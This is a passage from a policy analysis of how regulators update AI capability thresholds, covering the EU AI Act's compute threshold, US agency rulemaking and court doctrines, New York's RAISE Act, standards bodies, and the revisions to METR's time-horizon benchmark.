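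Industry wanted the Commission's guidelines to loosen the rules on counting compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to leave out compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that much of that data never reaches the final training run and that developers cannot separate out the part that does. The Commission still counted compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. It had little choice, because Recital 111 names synthetic data generation as part of the total. Recitals don't bind in the way articles do, but courts use them to interpret the law, so this one limits what the Commission can change through guidelines.

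The Act gives less direction on models that one company builds and another modifies, so the Commission set its own threshold for them. The second company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, a company that knows the figure can use about 3.3 × 10^25 operations before it becomes a provider, ten times the limit for a company that doesn't.

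The one-third test can also make coverage depend on who did the extra training. Suppose a model took 0.8 × 10^25 operations to train and somebody adds another 0.25 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If the original developer did the extra training, it all counts as one model and the Act's presumption applies. If another company did it, the addition is just under a third of the original, so that company normally does not become a provider. The original developer's model is still at 0.8 × 10^25, so nobody has the systemic-risk duties for the modified model unless the Commission intervenes.

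*Key concerns* had asked the Commission not to add the two amounts together in such cases. It argued that a small firm could cross the threshold with a trivial change, or might skip a minor safety fix to avoid crossing it. Those objections are reasonable. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach one-third, and that the test is indicative and may change. The choice of one-third will matter more as later training takes up more of the total, and the Commission can revise it without a delegated act.

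### The case for 10^26

Most of the public pressure has been to raise the threshold. *Key concerns* asked for a quick delegated act raising it to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on August 2, 2025. It called 10^25 too blunt because that threshold covered models less capable than those the legislature had intended to cover. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, the change would remove roughly two-thirds of the models above the threshold at the end of 2026.

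The same submission called capability tests the best metric in principle, but said benchmarks saturated too quickly to rely on them fully. It proposed a capability test as an "optional alternative" to compute. Making the test optional can only loosen the rule, because a company will choose whichever measure exempts its model. The proposal would be fairer if the test also covered efficient models below the compute threshold.

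In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. This comes close to redefining the threshold for convenience, though a government can have a selfish motive and still be right about the number. An increase to 10^26 would leave the largest American models covered and mainly help developers with smaller budgets, including European ones.

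Some experts with no obvious commercial interest also wanted a change. According to Bertuzzi, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, was among those who supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already had a basic rebuttal mechanism, so they presumably wanted a fuller one.

The think tank CERRE (2025) objected more to the metric than to the threshold's value. It argued that thresholds based on a single quantity had moved the Act away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works inside. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not address that objection.

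The European Commission said its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had a research project on what should count as a general-purpose model. The Centre also set up a pool of experts to advise on classifying models, including those with systemic risk. The experts' advice informed the 2025 guidelines, which said benchmarks might play a part later. So far this work has had more visible influence on the guidelines than on the 10^25 figure.

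### What has happened since

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief national governments in September on updating the threshold. It preferred to handle this separately from a wider package of changes to EU digital law. By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of additional models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

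Parliament and the Council could also have changed the threshold through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which they adopted in July. It amended the AI Act in many places but left 10^25 in Article 51 and kept the same instruction to the Commission. Its changes to Article 97 mostly add new delegated powers to that article's lists. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Omnibus as a response to problems in applying the law, such as missing technical standards.

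The Commission must adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027 on how the Act's rules for high-risk systems overlap with existing product safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Parliament and the Council did not set a deadline for the compute threshold, though they could have done so in the same text. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft act on the threshold since then.

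Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding access to models, ordering providers to reduce risks and imposing fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it will still start with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail.

### Two explanations for the delay

On one reading, the EU's experience shows that delegating the power to change a metric doesn't keep it current. The legislature expected the 10^25 threshold to change and let the Commission change it quickly without a new law, but the number is about three years old. An official who has to justify any new figure to governments, companies and scientists may find it easier to leave the old one alone, as a legislature does.

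A staff shortage could add to the delay. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organization, for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But staffing explains only part of the delay, because the European Commission completed detailed rules on how it would evaluate models and conduct cases that could end in fines. It evidently could write secondary rules when it gave them priority. A small office also has a reason to raise the threshold, since that would leave it fewer models to supervise.

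On another reading, the Commission was right to wait. Raising the threshold in 2026 would have freed models from the systemic-risk duties just as officials gained the power to inspect them and before they knew much about them. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the threshold rose to 10^26 before then, many of these models would never have to meet those duties.

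Algorithmic progress strengthens this case. If training efficiency has improved threefold a year since late 2023, a model trained with 10^25 operations today is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 would have been then. Even at twofold a year, the equivalent is 8 × 10^25, roughly four times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Models near the threshold are probably more dangerous now than those the legislature had in mind, although they are further behind the most advanced models. As with relative thresholds, the case for raising the number depends on whether the law is meant to control dangerous capabilities or to follow the most advanced models.

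The Commission faced political pressure on both sides of the decision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, who feared that Washington would treat enforcement as an attack on American business. A higher threshold would have been an easy concession to companies and to two of the EU's most powerful governments. The Commission has not raised the threshold, which somewhat supports the cautious reading.

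The Commission had a safer option than doing nothing, which counts against that reading. It could have raised the compute threshold and added a benchmark test in the same delegated act, to exclude weak models while still covering capable ones. It has not publicly proposed this. It also has not announced that it would reconsider the threshold after a year of enforcement, which one would expect it to do if it were waiting for evidence.

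The motive for the delay remains uncertain, but it has kept more models under supervision, because the main proposal was to loosen the rule. If the Commission had needed to lower the threshold, the same delay would have left capable models below it, and a small staff would have had to find and designate them one at a time. The Act would be stronger if it made the Commission decide every year whether to change the threshold and publish its reasons, even when it decides to keep it. Outsiders could then at least tell whether the Commission had kept the threshold out of caution or neglect. The FRONTIER Act would require something similar of an American official every two years.

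## Rulemaking by American agencies

An American agency can change a capability metric without a vote in Congress if a statute gives it the power. It normally has to propose the change publicly, answer objections and defend the result in court if somebody sues. A metric can become more outdated during this process, but faster procedures remove some of the protection against a convenient redefinition.

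### From proposal to lawsuit

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual procedure, known as notice and comment. To change a definition such as "frontier model", an agency goes through these steps:

1. It identifies a statute that authorizes the change.
2. It drafts the new definition. If the rule is significant, it sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that weighs costs and benefits and gathers objections from other departments.
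3. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. It considers the comments, revises the text and sends a significant rule to OIRA a second time.
5. It publishes the final rule with its answers to the main objections. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major rule.
6. Anyone the rule harms can sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step or gave inadequate reasons.

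*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that an agency takes several months to several years to issue a final rule, and that OIRA review typically adds several months. OIRA has up to 90 days for each review and can extend that period. Two 90-day reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait before the rule takes effect add up to 300 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a developer would by then need only about 40% of the original compute to reach the same capability.

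OIRA can also send a rule back to the agency, which in effect lets the White House veto it. Companies can request meetings with OIRA staff while a rule is under review. Congress can exempt a rule from review by statute, and OIRA can waive review.

Since January 2025, Executive Order 14192 has also required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Lowering a compute threshold would generally count as a new burden under the order, while raising one could count toward the repeals. The order exempts national security rules, which might include some AI rules.

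### Good cause and the 2023 chip rule

An agency can skip notice and comment, or the wait before a rule takes effect, if it shows "good cause", meaning that the normal steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts interpret this exception narrowly and are reluctant to accept an emergency that the agency created by waiting. An agency that had watched a compute threshold go out of date for two years would have a weak case. An agency would have a stronger case if a developer suddenly matched the leading models with a fraction of the compute.

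The exception can also help an agency loosen rules. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use it to skip public comment when repealing regulations they considered unlawful.

*Legal Considerations* cites an October 2023 rule on AI chips as an example of an agency moving quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded a set processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China.

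The 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange test and relied on total processing performance and performance density, the metrics that the AI OVERWATCH bills later used. The old limits stayed in force until the new ones took effect, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* (2023).

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new limits as an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal while the agency collects comments. *Legal Considerations* says the bureau waived the 30-day wait, but the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), says most provisions had a 30-day delay. The two seem to count from different dates. The rule took effect on November 17, which was 31 days after the bureau released the text but 23 days after the Federal Register published it.

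The bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most of its work from notice and comment and from the usual court review, so it did not need to show good cause for skipping the proposal stage. It argued that a six-month delay before the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

Some companies objected that the bureau had consulted them too little and had written rules that few people could understand. The bureau received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and used them, along with advice from its industry committees, to revise the chip metrics.

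The chip rule is good evidence that an agency can replace a metric quickly. The bureau took about a year to drop a test that a company had designed chips to avoid, while dropping MTOPS took more than ten years. But the bureau had an unusual exemption and a national security reason to hurry, and most agencies regulating domestic AI developers would have neither.

### Three delegations

Even a fast procedure helps little if the agency cannot change the outdated part of the metric. The table compares the powers that three American measures gave agencies.

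| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Final SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | US Commerce Department | California Government Operations Agency | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can it change the number? | Yes | Yes, for compute | No |
| Can it change the quantity measured? | Yes | No | No |
| What the text fixes | A general description of dangerous models | Compute as the metric, and a $100 million cost floor | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties |
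| If the agency does nothing | 10^26 applies | 10^26 applies | 10^26 applies |

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department the widest discretion. It described in words the models that concerned the government and told the department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting. That phrase did not require the department to use compute, so it could have switched to benchmark scores. Until the department defined those conditions, the order applied a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

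The department made little use of this freedom. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, it proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure and mainly set out how often companies would report. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset, from 2027, both the compute threshold and a lower threshold for models made by fine-tuning one that the law already covered. But the compute threshold applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that figure. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to less expensive models by lowering the compute threshold.

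Suppose 10^26 operations cost $200 million. A model trained with fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations would then fall below the law's $100 million cost threshold, so lowering the compute threshold past that point would not cover any more models. If the price of compute then fell to a quarter, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would cost only $75 million, and the law would not cover it wherever the agency set the compute threshold. The agency could always narrow the law by raising the compute threshold, but its power to widen the law would shrink as compute became cheaper.

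### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes duties on frontier developers similar to those in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority in the amended act as broad. That authority covers developers' duties but does not extend to the act's numerical threshold.

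The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines a frontier model by the fixed figure of 10^26 operations. A separate section, which does not mention the definitions, lets the new office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. A rule that replaced 10^26 with another number would contradict the statute, and a court would almost certainly strike it down. From 2028, the office can recommend changes to the act in a yearly report, but the legislature would have to make them.

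The office has more discretion over the counting method. The act uses the same counting rule as SB 53, and that rule leaves the status of synthetic data open. The office could probably settle that question by rule, as part of implementing the act, and its answer could determine whether the act applies to a model near the threshold.

A federal proposal would divide the power in a similar way, again making the less visible part of the metric easier to change. Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, officials would only recommend new definitions, while the Commerce Secretary could make rules on which modifications are "substantial" or "material", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

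New York's office appears not to have made any rules under the act yet. In September, less than four months before the act takes effect, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the office's first full-time employee, a technology lawyer, would be its deputy director. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026).

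Another rule from the same department suggests how long the first one might take. In May 2025, Hochul signed a law regulating "buy now, pay later" loans. The department released draft rules for informal comment in February 2026 and published a formal proposal on July 15, according to Steptoe's *NY DFS Unveils Proposed BNPL Regulations*. Orrick's *New York Proposes Comprehensive BNPL Rule* (2026) reports a 60-day comment period and says the rule would take effect 180 days after adoption. Even if the department had adopted the rule the day comments closed, it would not have taken effect until March 2027, 22 months after Hochul signed the law.

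The legislature was quicker when it amended the RAISE Act itself. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6 and Hochul signed it on March 27, 80 days later. The amendment included new compute and revenue thresholds. The case was unusual because the governor and the legislature had agreed on the changes beforehand. Still, an agency, especially a new one with few staff, is not always faster than a legislature.

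### What the courts allow

A federal agency that can change a metric must expect a lawsuit over the limits of that power. Three lines of Supreme Court cases matter most in such a lawsuit.

For forty years, the doctrine of *Chevron* deference required federal courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

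*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. In 2010, the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the court would decide which definition fit the statute better, and the manufacturers would be more likely to win.

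"Frontier model" is at least as open to argument as "small". If Congress used the phrase without saying who should define it, a company could challenge any number an agency chose. The equivalence clause in the early version of SB 1047 would have had the same problem in a federal law, because an agency that published a yearly compute figure for it would be interpreting the statute without clear permission. *Loper Bright* limits an agency much less where Congress has expressly told it to define a term. Courts then check whether the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons.

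The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have let the EPA push power companies to switch from coal to other sources.

This could be a serious obstacle to replacing a metric. *Legal Considerations* imagines a law that requires licenses for frontier models and lets an agency update the "technical conditions" that define them. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then somebody invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A company could argue that Congress never clearly approved this extension, even though "technical conditions" seems broad enough to include it. An agency that only adjusted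 the compute threshold would face less legal risk, but no sensible threshold would solve the problem here.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. Many lawyers expected the Court to adopt something like it.

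Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that Congress had to put a rate or a cap in the statute. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that it was enough for Congress to state the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority.

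Under the decision, Congress can let an agency set a charge worth billions of dollars a year without a numerical cap, so it can very probably let one set a compute threshold without writing a number into the statute. The statute would still need to state what the threshold is for. The ruling does not remove the major questions problem, because that doctrine concerns whether Congress actually gave the agency the power, not whether it was allowed to.

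These are federal doctrines, and state courts apply their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's indoor smoking rules partly because the agency had settled a policy question on which the legislature had failed to agree. A developer could cite that case against New York's new office if the office tried to turn its power over reporting into a much broader power.

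### Drafting the power

Congress can avoid much of this litigation by writing the delegation carefully. The main choices are these:

- Name the term. An instruction to "define and update the definition of frontier model" is much safer than a general power to carry out the act.
- Say which parts of the metric the agency may change. If Congress wants it to be able to replace compute with pretraining loss or test results, the statute should mention that possibility.
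- State the purpose and the factors to weigh, such as evidence of dangerous capabilities, gains in efficiency, the cost of compliance and how easily outsiders can check the measurement.
- Set a deadline for the first rule and for each review, and keep a fixed number in force until the agency acts.

Congress can also shorten notice and comment, which it created by statute, or override OIRA review by exempting the rule. A 30-day comment period seems reasonable for changing only the number, but changing the quantity measured needs a longer one because outsiders have to work out which models would move in or out of scope.

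The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, includes some of these features. It would require the RAISE Act office to adopt minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 1, 2028, and to review them every year. Updates would have to account for new science, technical advances, safety incidents and gaps in the existing rules. The bill concerns developers' duties and would not change the 10^26 threshold, but a legislature could draft a power to change the threshold in the same way.

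If Congress gives an agency only a narrow power to change the metrics, that power may not cover the next change in technology. A very broad power lets unelected officials decide whom to regulate and invites a challenge under the major questions doctrine. A reasonable compromise is for Congress to list the permitted metrics and state a clear purpose, although it would have to foresee roughly what kinds of metric might be useful.

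### Expertise, capture and changes of government

The usual argument for agencies is that they know more than legislators and can act sooner. An agency can employ people who test models every week, while members of Congress have to deal with every area of policy. That advantage depends on hiring, and New York's office started with one person. The state has tried to fill the gap with a research center that will draw on more than 80 scientists to test AI systems. The scientists will not work for the office, but their work may help it.

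A better argument is that rulemaking leaves a record. The agency has to publish its reasons and answer objections, and a court can compare the reasons with the objections. This also applies when an agency loosens a rule. In 1981, the Reagan administration repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

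By the same logic, an agency that raised a compute threshold because it covered too many harmless models might have to explain why it had not added a capability test instead. It would have to show good reasons for the change, but would not have to prove that the new threshold was better than the old one.

Court review probably restrains tightening more than loosening, though. If a lower threshold brings a company under the rule, the company can easily show harm. Someone who objects to a higher threshold has to show a concrete injury of their own, and a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe may not qualify. The challengers in the airbag case were insurers, who stood to pay for the accidents.

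The main argument against letting agencies change the metrics is that the companies they regulate may come to dominate them. Those companies hold most of the data on training compute, can afford to comment on every proposal, and hire people who used to work for the regulator. Close contact with industry doesn't always weaken a metric. In the case of the chip rule, the bureau consulted its industry committees and still closed the gap that Nvidia had used. But national security officials had strong reasons to tighten that rule, and a regulator with weaker support inside the government might give way to companies more easily.

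Changes of government are a more immediate danger. A new president can appoint officials who dislike a rule and propose to repeal it. Repealing a final rule normally requires another round of notice and comment, which takes months and gives opponents of the repeal a chance to sue, but officials can stop enforcing the rule much sooner. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

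A metric set by executive order is even easier to change. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after President Biden issued it. He did not have to take comments or give specific reasons for dropping the 10^26 threshold. Grok-3, which exceeded that threshold, came out the following month. California and New York have since put the same number into statutes, which a president cannot revoke by order.

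## Standards bodies and benchmark maintainers

A law can leave measuring AI capabilities to a body outside government, such as a standards committee or research group. These groups routinely write test questions and time programmers on tasks, and few legislatures or new regulators employ people who do this work. A legislature that relies on them gains their expertise but may also give them the power to change which models the law covers.

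Lawmakers usually give an outside document legal effect in one of two ways. They can make it binding by naming it in the law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Or they can state the duty in general terms and presume that a company following the document has met it. Companies can then comply in some other way, but most will follow the document because it spares them an argument with the regulator.

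### Fixed and current editions

A law can refer to a specific edition of a standard or to whichever edition is current. If it names a specific edition, the legal requirement stays the same until a legislature or agency adopts a revised one. If it refers to the current edition, the organization that maintains the standard changes the legal requirement every time it revises the document.

When American federal agencies cite an outside standard in a rule, they generally have to name a specific edition, because each approval from the Office of the Federal Register covers only one. These references can become very old. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's forklift rule required new trucks to meet a 1969 standard, and in 2022 the agency was still only proposing to update the reference.

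Under Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a company that finds a violation through its own internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the latest version of a federal risk profile for generative AI, or with another recognized framework. Federal officials can therefore change what counts as a defense in Texas without the state legislature's approval, and they may do so for political reasons. In July 2025, the Trump administration called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework on which the profile is based.

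A 1996 Pennsylvania law let insurers limit workers' compensation benefits for workers whose impairment was below 50%, as rated under the most recent edition of an American Medical Association guide. The guide was in its fourth edition then and its sixth by the time a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz's knee injury at 10%. Protz argued that the legislature had given a private association control over the law. The state's supreme court agreed in 2017 and struck down the provision. A year later, the legislature named the sixth edition in the law and lowered the threshold to 35%, which let more workers keep full benefits under the newer method. A legislature that ties AI duties to a test score should likewise choose the test version and the threshold together.

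### Private groups with public power

The constitutional objection to letting private groups set binding rules dates back at least to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and most miners agree on wages and hours that then bound everyone else. The Court objected that Congress had given power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. Most private groups also have no duty to explain their decisions.

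A private group may usually propose a rule as long as a public agency keeps the final say. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, where a private company estimates how much money the telephone subsidy fund will need, but the Federal Communications Commission can revise the estimate.

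An agency must have real control over the metrics a private body writes for it. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject those rules only on narrow grounds and could not rewrite them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission power to change the rules.

A statute that covered every model above a score published by a named research group would be open to the same challenge, because the group's staff would in effect decide who had legal duties. An agency could more safely adopt one edition of the group's method by rule while keeping the power to modify the method and correct individual scores.

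EU law has a similar limit. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution could not give private bodies wide discretion over policy. In 2016 and 2024, the Court also held that the technical standards the Commission adopts form part of EU law, and that the public has a strong interest in reading them for free. That principle is hard to apply to AI benchmarks because companies could train their models on published questions. A useful test therefore has to keep most of its questions secret from the companies whose scores could bring them under the law.

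### Europe's AI standards committee

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it follows a "harmonised standard". The European Commission requests these standards from CEN and CENELEC, which according to Euronews (2025) consist of 34 national standards bodies. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts seek consensus, and the national bodies then comment and vote, usually twice. Larger countries' votes count for more.

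A published standard gains the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The reference names a dated edition, so a later revision has to go through the same check. The Commission can therefore veto the committee's text, but it depends on the committee to write one. If no adequate standard arrives, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

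CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the work by August 2025 but moved the date to 2026. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international standards did not cover.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' boards adopted in October 2025 to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the boards could skip the second vote if the first went well. That quarter is now two-thirds over, and the Commission can review the standards only after they are published. Parliament and the Council have meanwhile postponed some of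 the Act's duties, and the European Parliament now expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, a year later than first planned. The committee has no power to amend the Act, but its lateness contributed to this delay.

Finishing the drafts in a small group is faster, but fewer people see the choices being made. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had already received a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but the Ombudsman's requests are not binding.

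None of these standards sets the 10^25 threshold. But the Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and one that specified how to test a model's capabilities could matter a great deal in a rebuttal.

### ISO, IEC and the American center

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee, where each participating country has one vote. A draft generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. A standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, and members review it at least every five years.

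Those periods are reasonable for vocabulary or management practices, which most published AI standards cover, but they are far too long for a compute threshold because training efficiency improves so fast. ISO and IEC could more usefully standardize how to count training compute, since a shared definition would stay valid when the threshold changed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that would advise Congress under the Great American AI Act draft. Its staff write voluntary guidance, publish drafts for comment and decide on the final text without a vote. The center's predecessor published draft guidance on the misuse of AI models in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025, so one round took about six months. The administration can also change the center's priorities without a vote in Congress, as it did in June 2025 when it renamed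 the center and directed it toward national security and American competitiveness.

OpenAI proposed a larger role for CAISI in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, under which the center would evaluate frontier models before release and develop metrics for dangers such as AI systems that improve themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring these dangers and that CAISI would develop them with the companies it measures. It also points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A company would then gain from any dispute that delayed the choice of metric. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but CAISI could take their evidence and still choose the metric alone.

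### The EU code of practice

The EU used a faster process for its code of practice on general-purpose models, which sets out ways to comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair working groups and write the text. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers, which some campaign groups criticized as privileged access.

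Work on the code began in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts by March 2025 and the final version that July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and a board of national representatives then judged it adequate. The process took about ten months, compared with more than three years for the harmonised standards the Commission requested in 2023.

The AI Act tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code "as appropriate", and the Commission expects one at least every two years. Participants have no vote, so the chairs and the Commission can settle a disagreement that would hold up a standards committee for months. But companies choose whether to sign. Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, which is a reason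 to sign, but not a compelling one. A much stricter code could lose signatories, and companies can use that risk in negotiations.

### METR's time horizon

The measures that people actually cite when they compare models come from small research groups, whose staff can revise them in days. METR's time horizon is one of the best known. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled human needs for each. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

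p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length of task at which the chance of success is 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mainly because some tasks had confusing descriptions or incorrect scoring, or could be passed by cheating. It also wanted more long tasks, since few of the existing ones were still hard for the best models. It switched testing software at the same time. The table applies two imaginary legal thresholds to the scores from before and after these changes.

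| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change | Threshold of 2 hours | Threshold of 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | Free | Free |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | Free | Free |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | Free, then covered | Free |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | Covered | Free, then covered |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | Covered | Covered |

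METR's central estimate for OpenAI's o3 would have exceeded the two-hour threshold by one minute, but the 95% interval ran from 74 to 201 minutes. A law would have to specify whether the central estimate is enough.

An agency could try to adjust the threshold to keep the same models covered. No single conversion factor would work, because the revision lowered the old models' scores and raised the new ones'. Any threshold above 121 minutes and below 214 would divide the models in the table as the original two-hour threshold did. That gives the agency plenty of room to choose a convenient figure, since a model developed later might score anywhere in that range.

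METR made another correction on March 3. Its fitting procedure had included a term that favored flatter curves, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A model with a corrected horizon of 12 hours could have scored as much as 15 hours the day before. This was a plain error and METR was right to fix it at once, but changing a few lines of code would have released a company just above a 13-hour threshold from its duties.

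Other choices, such as whether to count published tasks, are matters of judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the full set of tasks. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks it had published. Excluding those tasks would be defensible, since a developer might have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. But if the legal threshold were 10 hours, Anthropic could have argued for the exclusion in good faith and avoided being covered by the law.

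METR's time horizons also depend on how failed human attempts are treated. METR leaves these attempts out of its human times. When an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for them, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's measure is therefore better for showing how fast models improve than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

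Equal steps on the time-horizon scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislature that raised a threshold tenfold could therefore be making a small or large change, depending on where the threshold started.

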